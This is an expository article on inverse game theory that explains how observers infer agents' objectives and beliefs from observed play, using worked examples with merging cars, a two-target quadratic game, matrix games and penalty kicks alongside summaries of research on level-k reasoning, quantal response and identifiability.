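# Inferring other agents' objectives from limited observations: inverse games, depth of reasoning and mistaken beliefs

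## Inverse games and the two meanings of "level"

An inverse game is the problem of inferring what each of several interacting agents is trying to achieve from how they behave. Ordinary game theory predicts agents' behaviour from their aims. The inverse problem arises when someone can watch an interaction but can't observe the participants' aims directly, as with cars in traffic, bidders in an auction or firms that set prices. It is harder than inferring a single agent's aims because each agent's actions depend on what it expects the others to do.

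Suppose two cars are side by side on a motorway, where an entry lane merges shortly before an exit. Both drivers slow down, and neither changes lane. Each may want to stay in lane. Or the driver on the right may want to join the motorway and the driver on the left may want to leave it, but each wrongly thinks the other wants to stay in lane, so both hold back to let the other pass. Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives*, study a deadlock of this kind, in which two drivers misjudge each other's target lane. An observer who overlooked this mistake would conclude that both drivers want to stay in lane, and would then predict their next moves badly.

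### Objectives, best responses and equilibrium

An agent's objective is what it tries to achieve, written as a cost to minimise or, with the sign reversed, a payoff to maximise. A driver's cost might grow with distance from a target lane, deviation from a preferred speed, and hard steering or braking. The observer is whoever infers the objective, either an outsider or one of the agents. The observer usually assumes the general form of the cost but doesn't know its numerical parameters $\theta$, such as the target lane and the weight on speed. Agent $i$'s cost is then $J^i(u^i, u^{-i}; \theta^i)$, where $u^i$ denotes its own actions and $u^{-i}$ denotes everyone else's.

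A best response is the action, or the whole plan, that gives an agent its lowest cost given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent can gain by changing only its own. In symbols, the starred strategies form an equilibrium if

$$J^i(u^{i*}, u^{-i*}; \theta^i) \le J^i(u^i, u^{-i*}; \theta^i)$$

for every agent $i$ and every alternative $u^i$ open to it. For cars in continuous motion, Khan and colleagues settle for a local version, in which no small change of plan helps.

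As an example with invented payoffs, suppose both drivers want to change lanes and both know it. Going is worth 1 to a driver if the other holds back and −10 if both go. Holding back is worth 0. There are two equilibria in which one driver goes and the other holds back. Both holding back for certain is not an equilibrium, since either driver could gain 1 by going. If drivers can randomize, there is a third equilibrium in which each goes with probability 1/11, and both then hold back in about 83 per cent of encounters. One episode at the merge is therefore weak evidence, even if nobody makes a mistake.

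### Working backwards

*Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) defines an inverse game as a game without its payoff functions, plus a record of the strategies the players used. A solution is a set of payoff functions that would make those strategies a Nash equilibrium.

Real records are noisy and have gaps, so observers often look for the best fit instead of an exact one. The maximum likelihood estimate is the single parameter value under which the observations $y$ are most probable:

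$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \; p(y \mid \theta).$$

Evaluating this formula in a game takes a lot of computation, because the observer has to solve for the game's equilibrium under each candidate $\theta$ before calculating how probable the data would be if the agents had followed it. Khan and colleagues assume Gaussian measurement noise of equal size in every direction, so the estimate is the $\theta$ whose equilibrium path has the smallest squared distance to the recorded path.

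A posterior keeps more information. It is the set of probabilities of all parameter values after the observer combines prior knowledge with the observations:

$$p(\theta \mid y) \propto p(y \mid \theta)\, p(\theta).$$

Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013) point out in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* that a maximum likelihood estimate does not show how far one could move the parameter before the fit got much worse. With only a few observations, that is often what one most needs to know.

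A parameter $\theta$ is identifiable if perfect data of the given kind would determine it uniquely, which means that no two values of $\theta$ assign the same probabilities to every possible observation. If a parameter is not identifiable, more of the same data will not settle its value. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that an agent's reward can be unidentifiable even under perfect information about its optimal behaviour. For example, a payoff of zero everywhere is consistent with anything the agent does. Other parameters affect behaviour only in some situations. Khan and colleagues point out that observations cannot improve the estimate of one agent's belief about another while small changes in that belief make no difference to the first agent's behaviour. For example, watching two cars a kilometre apart does not show what each driver thinks the other wants.

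### Where the problem came from

The single-agent version of the problem was studied first. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) took a Markov decision process, a model of an agent that moves from state to state and collects rewards, and looked for the reward functions under which an observed policy would be optimal. They characterised the full set of these functions, which was large, so they used a heuristic that favours the reward separating the observed policy most sharply from worse ones. This let them find a reward by linear programming, a kind of optimisation that computers handle efficiently. Two of their three algorithms need the agent's complete policy, while the third works from a finite set of observed trajectories.

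With several agents, each agent's optimal action depends on what the others do. *Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2011) therefore replaces optimality with regret, which is how much a player would have gained on average by following some switching rule, such as "whenever I was about to brake, accelerate instead". It also lets players coordinate through a shared signal, as drivers do at a traffic light. If no player can gain by departing from the recommended action, the result is a correlated equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players choose independently.

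Waugh and colleagues considered every payoff function that is linear in a list of known features, rather than trying to identify the one true objective. They required the predicted behaviour to have no more regret than the observed behaviour under all of these functions, and chose the most random prediction that met this requirement. They showed that this method needs only a small number of observations to predict accurately, but it can do so without identifying what the players want.

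In *Inverse Game Theory*, Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016) studied how the difficulty of inferring payoffs depends on the size and structure of a game. A full payoff table has an entry for every combination of actions, so ten drivers with two actions each need 1,024 entries per driver. If each driver's payoff depends only on their own action and those of two neighbours, each needs only eight. For games with compact descriptions like this, they proved that an observer who knows the structure (who affects whom) can find payoffs consistent with an observed equilibrium in polynomial time, so the work does not grow exponentially as players are added. If the observer must also infer the structure, the problem is NP-hard in general, which means that computer scientists don't expect a fast method to exist. Computing a Nash equilibrium is intractable even for two players, but finding payoffs that explain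 an observed one is easy, because the equilibrium conditions are linear inequalities in the unknown payoffs once the play is known.

The question has not changed much since. In *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) still infer payoffs from observed equilibrium play, but they estimate the feasible payoff set, which contains all payoffs consistent with the behaviour, rather than selecting one.

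Every method of this sort assumes some model of how objectives lead to behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that for a single agent, inferring a reward from a policy requires a behavioural model that connects them, and that in people the real connection is very complex. In games, the standard assumption has been equilibrium among agents who know one another's payoffs. Researchers have relaxed this assumption in different ways, and have used the word "level" for two of them.

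### Level as what the observer estimates

In level-1 inference, the observer assumes that the agents know one another's objectives and estimates each agent's objective. For the two drivers, this means estimating two sets of parameters, $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$. In level-2 inference, the observer also estimates what each agent believes the others' objectives are. This adds two more sets for the drivers, one for what each thinks the other wants. With $N$ agents, level-1 inference estimates $N$ sets of parameters and level-2 inference estimates $N^2$.

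In Khan and colleagues' model, each agent builds a hypothesised game from its own objective and its guesses about the others. It solves that game for an equilibrium, which includes a part for every agent, and carries out only its own part. At the merge, the joining driver solves a game in which the other car stays in its lane and drives on, so the joining driver's part is to wait. The leaving driver solves a game with the roles reversed and also waits. The outcome, which neither driver planned for, combines parts of two different equilibria.

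Level-1 inference is the special case of level-2 inference in which all the hypothesised games are the same, so the best level-2 estimate, which has more parameters to adjust, always fits the data at least as well as the best level-1 estimate. A better fit alone is therefore poor evidence that anyone held a mistaken belief. The model is also limited because each driver solves the hypothesised game as if both were playing it, so a driver can be wrong about the other's objective but cannot suspect that the other is wrong about his.

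### Level as how far an agent reasons

The other usage comes from experiments on how people play games. In the "level-k" model, $k$ is the number of steps of "what will the other do?" that an agent takes. *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) traces the model to Stahl and Wilson, Nagel, and Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta. Depth $k$ is a safer name for this number because Khan and colleagues list level-k work on driving among the forerunners of level-2 inference, although the two numbers measure different things.

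An agent of depth 0 does not think about the others and is usually assumed to pick among its actions at random. An agent of depth 1 plays a best response to depth 0, and an agent of depth 2 plays a best response to depth 1. With the payoffs above, a depth-1 driver assumes the other car is equally likely to go or hold back. Going is then worth ½ × 1 − ½ × 10 = −4.5 on average, so this driver holds back. A depth-2 driver expects the other to hold back, and goes. Depth 3 holds back again, and the choice keeps alternating at higher depths.

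These predictions depend on what we assume depth-0 drivers do. Wright and Leyton-Brown stress that one cannot use such a model without first specifying depth 0. If depth-0 drivers always held back out of habit, depth-1 drivers would go, depth-2 drivers would hold back, and every prediction in the last paragraph would be reversed.

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, changed what the deeper agents believe. In their cognitive hierarchy an agent plays a best response to a mixture of all lower depths, in their true relative proportions, where a level-k agent looks only one step down. They took the depths to follow a Poisson distribution, which a single number, the average depth, describes completely, and recommended an average of 1.5. A depth-2 driver then expects 40 per cent of the less sophisticated drivers to be depth 0 and 60 per cent depth 1. The other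 car goes with probability 0.2, going is worth 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, and the driver holds back. In fact no amount of extra depth makes going worthwhile here, because the few coin-tossers are too dangerous. (Wright and Leyton-Brown's posterior puts the average far lower, between 0.51 and 0.59, which would make the deeper drivers more cautious still.)

So the same act can imply different depths under the two variants. An observer who sees a driver go could infer depth 2 under level-k, but only depth 0 under the cognitive hierarchy.

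Neither variant concerns what the observer estimates. An observer could do level-1 inference on drivers of depth 2 by assuming that they know each other's objectives and stop reasoning after two steps. The agents in Khan and colleagues' level-2 model, by contrast, reason all the way to an equilibrium but start from mistaken beliefs.

### Noisy choice

People also fail to pick the best action even when they have worked it out, and they fail more often when the failure is cheap. Quantal response is the usual model of this: better actions are more likely but not certain. In its logit form, the probability that an agent chooses action $a$ is

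$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(\lambda\, u(a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\lambda\, u(a'))},$$

where $u(a)$ is the payoff the agent expects from $a$ and the sum runs over all its actions. The precision $\lambda$ is one divided by the temperature. At $\lambda = 0$ the choice is completely random, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches a best response.

A driver who is sure the other will hold back expects 1 from going and 0 from holding back. This driver goes 73 per cent of the time at $\lambda = 1$ and about 95 per cent at $\lambda = 3$. If the driver is sure the other will go, going is worth −10, and even at $\lambda = 1$ the driver mistakenly goes less than once in 20,000 encounters.

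Only the product of $\lambda$ and $u$ enters the formula, so doubling all the payoffs has the same effect as doubling $\lambda$. An observer therefore cannot tell from choices alone whether an agent cares a lot and chooses sloppily or cares less and chooses carefully. The observer has to get the scale of either $\lambda$ or $u$ from another source.

The formula also doesn't specify what behaviour the agent assumes of the others when it calculates $u(a)$. In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995), each player responds noisily to the others' actual noisy play. The result is a quantal response equilibrium, which approaches Nash equilibria as the noise goes to zero. In Stahl and Wilson's quantal level-k model, agents respond noisily to how they believe agents who reason less deeply will play. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri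 and Tatarenko, 2026) infers payoffs from simulated traffic at intersections and has players respond to everyone's previous move.

### Separate departures from equilibrium

An agent can depart from equilibrium with shared knowledge because it computes too little, chooses noisily, or is wrong about what the others want. *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies* (Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, 2008) contrasts noise with shallow reasoning. In quantal response equilibrium, players have accurate beliefs but don't always choose the best response, whereas players in the cognitive hierarchy best respond to inaccurate beliefs.

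In a cognitive hierarchy, the mistaken beliefs are about how other agents think. A depth-1 driver may know exactly which lane the other driver wants but not use that knowledge, whereas a driver in a level-2 model makes full use of a false belief about the lane.

There is decent evidence that noise and shallow reasoning are distinct in people. Wright and Leyton-Brown fitted five behavioural models to ten sets of experimental data on two-player games and scored them on choices left out of the fitting. Quantal level-k, which includes both noise and shallow reasoning, predicted best overall. The experimenters set the payoffs, so the comparison does not test for mistaken beliefs about what others want.

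At the merge, any of these departures can leave both cars waiting, but they differ in what would end the wait. If one driver switches on an indicator, a driver who had misread the other's intentions may correct the mistake and move. The indicator doesn't help a depth-1 driver, who still treats the other car as choosing at random. A noisy driver may go at the next opportunity even without an indicator. If both drivers wanted to stay in their own lanes from the start, there was no deadlock.

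## A worked example: one pair of actions, several sets of objectives

An observer can fit a record of play exactly and still be wrong about what the agents want. A constructed game, small enough to solve by hand, shows how. Agents 1 and 2 each pick a number, $u_1$ and $u_2$, at the same time. Each has a target $\theta_i$, which it would pick if it were alone, and each also dislikes being far from the other. Agent $i$'s cost is

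$$(u_i - \theta_i)^2 + w\,(u_i - u_j)^2,$$

where $w$ sets how much closeness matters. Everyone, including the observer, knows $w$. The observer wants to infer the targets.

The numbers below are invented, but *How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion?* (Bindel, Kleinberg and Oren, 2012) uses the same form of cost to model people in a social network. In that model, $\theta_i$ is a person's private opinion, $u_i$ is the opinion they express, and $w$ is the influence of a neighbour.

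### When each agent knows the other's target

Agent $i$'s cost is lowest where its derivative is zero, so $2(u_i - \theta_i) + 2w(u_i - u_j) = 0$. The best response is therefore a weighted average of the agent's own target and the other's number:

$$u_i = \frac{\theta_i + w\,u_j}{1 + w}.$$

In equilibrium this holds for both agents. Substituting agent 2's best response into agent 1's gives

$$u_1 = \frac{(1+w)\,\theta_1 + w\,\theta_2}{1 + 2w},$$

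and $u_2$ is the same with the targets swapped. Bindel and colleagues show that a game of this kind has only one equilibrium. So the trouble at the motorway merge, where one pair of objectives allowed several equilibria, can't arise here.

Let the true targets be $\theta_1 = 0$ and $\theta_2 = 6$, with $w = 1$. If the agents know both targets, they play (2, 4). An observer doing level-1 inference rearranges the best response into $\theta_i = (1+w)u_i - w\,u_j$ and recovers both targets, since 2 × 2 − 4 = 0 and 2 × 4 − 2 = 6. No other pair of targets fits. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* points out that an observer can recover the true parameters only if parameters and equilibria match one to one, and that even games with a unique equilibrium can fail this condition.

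This game meets it only because the observer knows $w$. If the observer didn't know $w$, the play (2, 4) would fit the targets $2 - 2w$ and $4 + 2w$ for every $w$. The targets could be (2, 4) if the agents don't care about each other ($w = 0$), or (−2, 8) if $w = 2$. *Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear-Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* (2026) finds a similar ambiguity in continuous-time games with quadratic costs, where many sets of cost parameters lead to the same equilibrium.

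### When each agent is wrong about the other

Now suppose each agent thinks the other's target is 3. Agent 1 solves a hypothesised game with targets 0 and 3, picks 1, and expects agent 2 to pick 2. Agent 2 solves one with targets 3 and 6, picks 5, and expects agent 1 to pick 4. They actually play (1, 5).

From these actions, level-1 inference gives targets of 2 × 1 − 5 = −3 and 2 × 5 − 1 = 9. Putting these targets back into the equilibrium formula gives exactly (1, 5), but both are wrong by 3. The mistake comes from assuming that agent 1 knew agent 2 would pick 5. If it had known this and still picked 1, its target would have to be well below 1. Agent 1 actually expected agent 2 to pick 2, so the observer has mistaken the effect of a false belief for a larger difference between the agents' targets.

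A longer record might have revealed a problem, because here the observer has only two numbers to fit and can adjust two targets to fit them. In the three-step games that Khan and colleagues simulated, the record contained more numbers than level-1 inference had parameters, and the fit of level-1 inference got much worse as the agents' beliefs diverged.

Level-2 inference doesn't make the false assumption, but it has four unknowns. Write $a$ for agent 1's own target and $b$ for what it believes agent 2's target to be. Agent 1's number is $(2a + b)/3$, so seeing a 1 tells the observer only that

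$$2a + b = 3.$$

The true pair (0, 3) satisfies this. So do the level-1 answer (−3, 9) and the pair (1, 1), in which agent 1 thinks both agents want the same thing. For agent 2, with own target $c$ and belief $d$, the line is $2c + d = 15$.

Skalse and Abate separate these two kinds of failure for single agents. A reward can be ambiguous even under the right behavioural model, and a wrong model can lead to a wrong reward. In this game, the level-2 observer is left with a line of possible answers that includes the true one. The level-1 observer gets a single answer, which looks more like knowledge but is false.

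Over a thousand noisy repetitions, agent 1's average choice would be very close to 1, but every point on the line predicts that average equally well. Using a posterior doesn't solve the problem, because the prior determines where on the line the estimate ends up. Suppose the observer starts with independent normal priors of equal spread for $a$ and $b$. As the data accumulate, the posterior mean approaches $a = 0.6$, $b = 1.8$ if both priors are centred on 3, and $a = 1.2$, $b = 0.6$ if both are centred on 0.

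Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2003) go further in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*. They prove that a model of noisy equilibrium play can match any pattern of play in a single game, provided every action has some chance of being played and the analyst may choose the noise distribution fairly freely. They conclude that a good fit in one game is uninformative, however often the players repeat it. To test the model, they compare behaviour across different games and restrict how the noise may change between them.

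### Changing the weight on closeness

If $w$ rises to 3 while the targets and beliefs stay the same, agent 1 picks (4 × 0 + 3 × 3)/7 = 9/7, about 1.29, and agent 2 picks 33/7, about 4.71. The level-1 estimate of (−3, 9) predicts 15/7 and 27/7, about 2.14 and 3.86. The actual gap between the agents shrinks from 4 to 3.43, but the predicted gap is 1.71. Someone who relied on this estimate and raised $w$ to bring the agents closer together would expect four times the effect they got.

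The error can even reverse the direction of a prediction. *Discerning Solution Concepts* (Kashaev and Salcedo, 2019) gives a two-firm example with markets where entry is profitable for either firm only if the other stays out. Exactly one firm enters such a market in Nash equilibrium, but neither enters if both are cautious. Because the analyst doesn't know how much competition hurts profits, assuming Nash equilibrium and assuming caution can both fit the same entry data, though the competition effect is smaller under Nash.

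Now a policymaker offers firm 1 a subsidy for entering markets that firm 2 does not enter. Under the Nash assumption, the subsidy must reduce the number of markets with no firm. If the firms are cautious, it can increase that number, because it creates more markets in which each firm stays out for fear of the other.

In the two-target game, the second value of $w$ also removes the ambiguity. Agent 1's choice of 9/7 gives a new line, $4a + 3b = 9$, which crosses $2a + b = 3$ only at $a = 0$, $b = 3$. Agent 2's lines, $2c + d = 15$ and $4c + 3d = 33$, cross at $c = 6$, $d = 3$, so all four unknowns are identified. This works because changing $w$ changes the weight of an agent's own target in its choice, from 2/3 when $w = 1$ to 4/7 when $w = 3$.

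*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives a single-agent version of this result. The agent chooses noisily among $k$ actions in each of $n$ states. Its rewards are $nk$ unknown numbers, but its choice probabilities give only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so $n$ unknowns remain free. If the observer also sees choices under the same rewards in a sufficiently different environment, or with a different discount factor (how much the agent values later rewards), the observer can identify the rewards up to a constant.

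How much the two contexts differ matters in practice. Cao and colleagues note that two environments can identify the reward in principle and still give an unstable estimate when the data contain errors. Suppose the observer reads agent 1's second number 0.1 too high. With contexts $w = 1$ and $w = 3$, the estimate moves from (0, 3) to (−0.35, 3.7), which is tolerable. With $w = 1$ and $w = 1.1$, it moves to (−3.2, 9.4), which is about as bad as level-1 inference.

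A similar context is also a poor test of an estimate. *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2026) reports that estimated costs carry over to systems with nearby dynamics, and that performance degrades linearly as the dynamics become less similar. This is useful if the estimated costs are roughly right, but false estimates can also predict well nearby. At $w = 1.1$, the false targets (−3, 9) predict agent 1's choice with an error of only 0.09.

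The context $w = 0$ is the most revealing here because each agent picks its own target regardless of its beliefs. An observer who can arrange the situation should therefore look for cases like this. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proposed that the learner choose the environments in which it watches an agent.

An observer inside the game can do something similar with its own moves. In *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025), the leader moves first and chooses its moves partly to learn the follower's cost, while also taking its own cost into account. If agent 2 openly commits to 5 when $w = 1$, agent 1 doesn't have to guess agent 2's move and answers 2.5. Agent 1's target is then 2 × 2.5 − 5 = 0.

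All of this assumes that the agents' beliefs stayed the same between the two contexts, but the agents have good reason to change them. Agent 1 expected a 2 and saw a 5. If it assumes that agent 2 knew its target, it will conclude that agent 2's target is 7.5. By the same reasoning, agent 2 will conclude that agent 1's target is −1.5. With $w = 3$ they then pick about 3.21 and 2.79, so agent 1 now picks the higher number. An observer who still assumes fixed beliefs will infer that agent 1's target is −6.75, and the fit will again be perfect. It would be safer to change the context before the agents see the result of the first round.

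### When an agent stops reasoning early

Limited depth of reasoning causes the same problem even when no agent has a false belief about targets. Let $w = 1$, and suppose both agent 1 and the observer know that $\theta_2 = 6$. The observer sees only that agent 1 picked 1.5. An agent of depth 0 picks its own target.

If agent 1 has depth 1, it expects agent 2 to pick 6 and picks the midpoint between its own target $\theta_1$ and 6, so $(\theta_1 + 6)/2 = 1.5$ and its target is −3. If it has depth 2, it expects agent 2 to respond to $\theta_1$ by picking $(6 + \theta_1)/2$. Its own choice is then $(3\theta_1 + 6)/4 = 1.5$, so its target is 0. If it plays the equilibrium, its target is −0.75.

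| Assumed reasoning of agent 1 | Number it expects from agent 2 | Inferred target | Predicted choice if $w = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 1 | 6 | −3 | 3.75 |
| Depth 2 | 3 | 0 | 1.13 |
| Depth 3 | 4.2 | −1.2 | 3.19 |
| Equilibrium | 3.75 | −0.75 | 2.14 |

As the depth of reasoning increases, the inferred target alternates between either side of the equilibrium answer and gets closer to it. This follows from Bindel and colleagues' result that repeated best responses in their game converge to the equilibrium.

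If the observer knew the target, they could infer the agent's depth from its choice. With $\theta_1 = 0$, agents of depth 0, 1, 2 and 3 pick 0, 3, 1.5 and 2.25. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) makes this a formal requirement, since an observer can infer depth from an action only if every depth in the range leads to a different action. Some games don't meet this requirement. For example, when two agents bargain over a pool of items and the best response is to claim whatever the other leaves, an agent of depth 2 makes the same claim as an agent of depth 0. The requirement also assumes that the payoffs are known. If the target is unknown, the observer can't infer the depth from a choice of 1.5, because an agent of each depth would pick 1.5 for some target.

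A second context helps here as well, since the four predictions for $w = 3$ are far apart, but it doesn't guarantee that the observer will find the right explanation. Suppose agent 1 has depth 2 and a target of 0, so it picks 1.5 and then 1.125. An observer who wrongly assumes equilibrium reasoning, but allows for a mistaken belief about agent 2, can fit both numbers exactly by giving agent 1 a target of 2.81 and a belief of −1.13. The fit is exact even though the model is wrong, because the model has two unknowns and only two numbers to fit. The observer needs a third context to discover the error, such as $w = 0$, where the observer predicts 2.81 but agent 1 picks 0.

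The other solution is to measure the agent's expectations. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, argued that observed choices may be consistent with many combinations of preferences and expectations, and that economists should measure expectations instead of assuming them. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, measured the expectations of 394 students who played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

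The students chose a strategy for each whole repeated game and, in the first and last games, also reported what they thought others would choose. Two students might both choose always to defect, one because she thinks others pick strategies at random (depth 1) and the other because she thinks others will always defect (depth 2). A researcher could distinguish them only by their reported beliefs.

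In the two-target game, a single honest report of what agent 1 expected would be enough to identify its target. If agent 1 picks 1.5 and says it expected a 3, its target is 2 × 1.5 − 3 = 0, however it arrived at the 3.

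## Matrix games: inferring payoffs from samples of play

In the two-target game, a single choice by each agent gave the observer a precise number. But many interactions offer only a few actions, such as going or holding back, and agents vary what they do from round to round. A matrix game represents such an interaction as a table of each agent's payoffs for every combination of actions. The observer watches many rounds, counts how often each agent takes each action, and infers the payoffs from these frequencies. This is level-1 inference, because no agent is mistaken about what the others want.

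### What exact equilibrium play shows

Take the equilibrium at the motorway merge in which each driver goes with probability 1/11. Suppose an observer knows these probabilities exactly and knows that holding back is worth 0. The observer doesn't know driver 1's payoff $g$ for going alone, or its payoff $c$ for going when the other driver also goes. A driver who sometimes goes and sometimes holds back must find the two equally good, so

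$$\tfrac{10}{11}\,g + \tfrac{1}{11}\,c = 0, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad c = -10g.$$

The true payoffs of 1 and −10 satisfy this, but so do 0.1 and −1. So do −1 and 10, which would mean that the driver dislikes an empty road and likes a collision.

The probabilities in this equation are driver 2's. Driver 1's own probability of going shows only that driver 1 uses both actions. Its exact value depends on driver 2's payoffs, because it must keep driver 2 indifferent. In an exact mixed equilibrium, the observer therefore learns about one agent's payoffs from how often the other agent takes each action.

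Setting $g$ and $c$ to zero also satisfies the equation. All-zero payoffs fit any behaviour in any game, because an agent whose actions don't affect its payoff can't gain by changing its strategy. Searching for the best-fitting payoffs may even push an observer's estimate towards zero. In *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026) score candidate payoffs by how much the agents could have gained in total by acting differently. In their model, halving all the payoff parameters halves this score, so setting them to zero gives a score of zero, the best possible. They prevent this with a constraint, such as requiring the parameters to be non-negative and add up to 1. They also warn that the constraint fixes only the scale, and that parameters that predict perfectly can still be wrong.

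Instead of choosing one answer, the observer can keep all of them. Barbara and colleagues do this for two agents with $n$ actions each. They write the game in losses, which each agent tries to minimise, and limit every loss to between −1 and 1. Let $x$ and $y$ be the agents' probabilities over their actions and $A$ be agent 1's table of losses. Then $(Ay)_i$ is agent 1's average loss if it always plays action $i$, and $x^\top A y$ is its average loss from playing as it does. The feasible payoff set for agent 1 contains every table $A$ with

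$$x^\top A y \le (Ay)_i \quad \text{for every action } i.$$

Agent 2's set has the same form. The condition requires that all the actions agent 1 uses have the same average loss and that no unused action has a lower one.

The set can be very large. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose stag or hare. In the usual version, it is an equilibrium for both to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. An observer who only sees them hunt stag can conclude that neither would gain by switching to hare alone. This gives one inequality per hunter, which does not constrain their payoffs when both hunt hare.

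One feasible table gives each hunter 2 if both hunt stag, 0 if they differ and −1 if both hunt hare. Under these payoffs a hunter should choose stag whatever the other does, so both hunting hare is no longer an equilibrium. Another feasible table creates equilibria in which one hunts stag and the other hunts hare. An observer who used either table to predict what the hunters would do elsewhere could be predicting behaviour in a different game.

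### Actions that agents rarely play

So far the observer has known the probabilities exactly. An observer with only a finite record may be unable to tell whether an agent plays an action rarely or never, and the two cases have very different implications for the agent's payoffs.

Barbara and colleagues show this with an example in which agent 1 has a usual action and a rare one, while agent 2 always does the same thing. If agent 1 never plays the rare action, the usual action's loss must be no higher than the rare action's. If agent 1 plays the rare action even once in a million rounds, the two losses must be equal. A loss of −1 for the usual action and 1 for the rare one is therefore feasible only if agent 1 never plays the rare action. If agent 1 plays it even once, the nearest feasible pair is 0 and 0, so both losses are off by 1.

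The rarer the action, the more rounds the observer needs to tell the two cases apart, but the gap between the two feasible sets stays the same. Barbara and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the set from a limited number of rounds if the action may be arbitrarily rare. They count an estimate as accurate to within $\epsilon$ if every table in the true set differs by at most $\epsilon$ in every entry from some table in the estimated set, and vice versa.

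The problem becomes solvable if the observer knows a floor $\pi_{\min}$, such that agents play each action either never or with at least that probability. To be accurate to within $\epsilon$ with probability $1 - \delta$, the observer then needs a number of rounds of the order of

$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\log\!\big(1/(1-\pi_{\min})\big)} + \frac{n + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

The left-hand term is the number of rounds it takes to find out which actions the agents use. If an agent plays an action 1 per cent of the time, the chance of missing it in $N$ rounds is $0.99^N$, which first falls below 5 per cent at 299 rounds. For an action played 0.1 per cent of the time, this takes 2,995 rounds. The right-hand term is the number of rounds it takes to measure the probabilities once the observer knows which are positive. It grows with the square of the precision, so halving the error takes four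 times as many rounds.

Barbara and colleagues prove that no method can do fundamentally better than this, and that a very simple method does as well, up to logarithmic factors. The observer treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities and returns every payoff table that would make them an equilibrium. If the observer has correctly identified which actions the agents use, the error in agent 1's losses is at most four times the total error in agent 2's frequencies. In the merge example, too, driver 2's moves revealed driver 1's payoffs.

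The floor is a demanding assumption because an observer can't confirm it from the record. If an action doesn't appear in 298 rounds, the observer can't tell whether the agent plays it 1 per cent of the time, 0.1 per cent of the time or never.

The alternative is to require only an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent could gain more than a tolerance $\alpha$ by switching to another action. The change is then less abrupt. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the usual action's loss may exceed the rare one's by up to 0.2 if agent 1 never plays the rare action, and by up to 0.21 if it plays the rare action 5 per cent of the time. The sets of compatible payoffs are otherwise the same. A mistake that an agent makes only one time in twenty adds little to its average loss, so it stays within the tolerance.

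Barbara and colleagues find that the observer needs no floor in this case, and that the number of rounds is of the order of

$$\frac{n + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2\,\alpha}$$

when $\epsilon$ is small. A stricter tolerance therefore costs more data: cutting $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the number of rounds by ten. With a tolerance of 0.01 in the example above, playing the rare action 5 per cent of the time means that it can be worse than the usual one by at most 0.2, whereas never playing it allows a difference of 2, the largest possible. A looser tolerance is cheaper, but lets in payoffs that exact equilibrium would exclude.

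Both results also assume that the agents' probabilities stay fixed throughout the record. Agents who are still learning the game would violate this assumption, and Barbara and colleagues leave that case to future work.

### How noisy choices reveal the size of a difference

Suppose an agent plays action A 90 per cent of the time, B 9 per cent and C 1 per cent. Under exact equilibrium, the agent must find all three equally good. Most people would instead conclude that the agent prefers A and sometimes makes mistakes. Quantal response provides a way to calculate the agent's preferences on that assumption.

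Write $u$ for an action's expected payoff and $\tau$ for the temperature, which is $1/\lambda$. Dividing the logit probabilities of two actions and taking the logarithm gives

$$\log \frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = \frac{u(a) - u(b)}{\tau}.$$

This is a linear equation in the payoffs. At a temperature of 1, A's payoff exceeds B's by log 10 = 2.30 and C's by log 90 = 4.50. Exact best responses would reveal only that the agent prefers A to the alternatives, while noisy choices also show by how much. Noisy choices are especially informative about actions that are almost as good as the best one, because the agent chooses these often enough for the observer to measure their frequency.

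In a game, an action's expected payoff depends on what the other agent does, but the observer can count that too. Take a penalty kick with invented payoffs. The kicker gets nothing if the keeper dives the right way. A kick to the left that beats the keeper is worth $\theta_1$, one to the right is worth $\theta_2$, and the keeper loses whatever the kicker gains. The observer finds that the kicker goes left 48.9 per cent of the time and the keeper dives to that same side 60.9 per cent of the time. The two equations, one for each player, are

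$$0.391\,\theta_1 - 0.609\,\theta_2 = \tau \log\frac{0.489}{0.511}, \qquad 0.489\,\theta_1 - 0.511\,\theta_2 = \tau \log\frac{0.609}{0.391}.$$

At a temperature of 1, the solution is $\theta_1 \approx 3$ and $\theta_2 \approx 2$. Goals on the left are worth more to the kicker, but the kicker aims there slightly less than half the time because the keeper guards that side. An observer who ignored the keeper would conclude that the kicker prefers the right.

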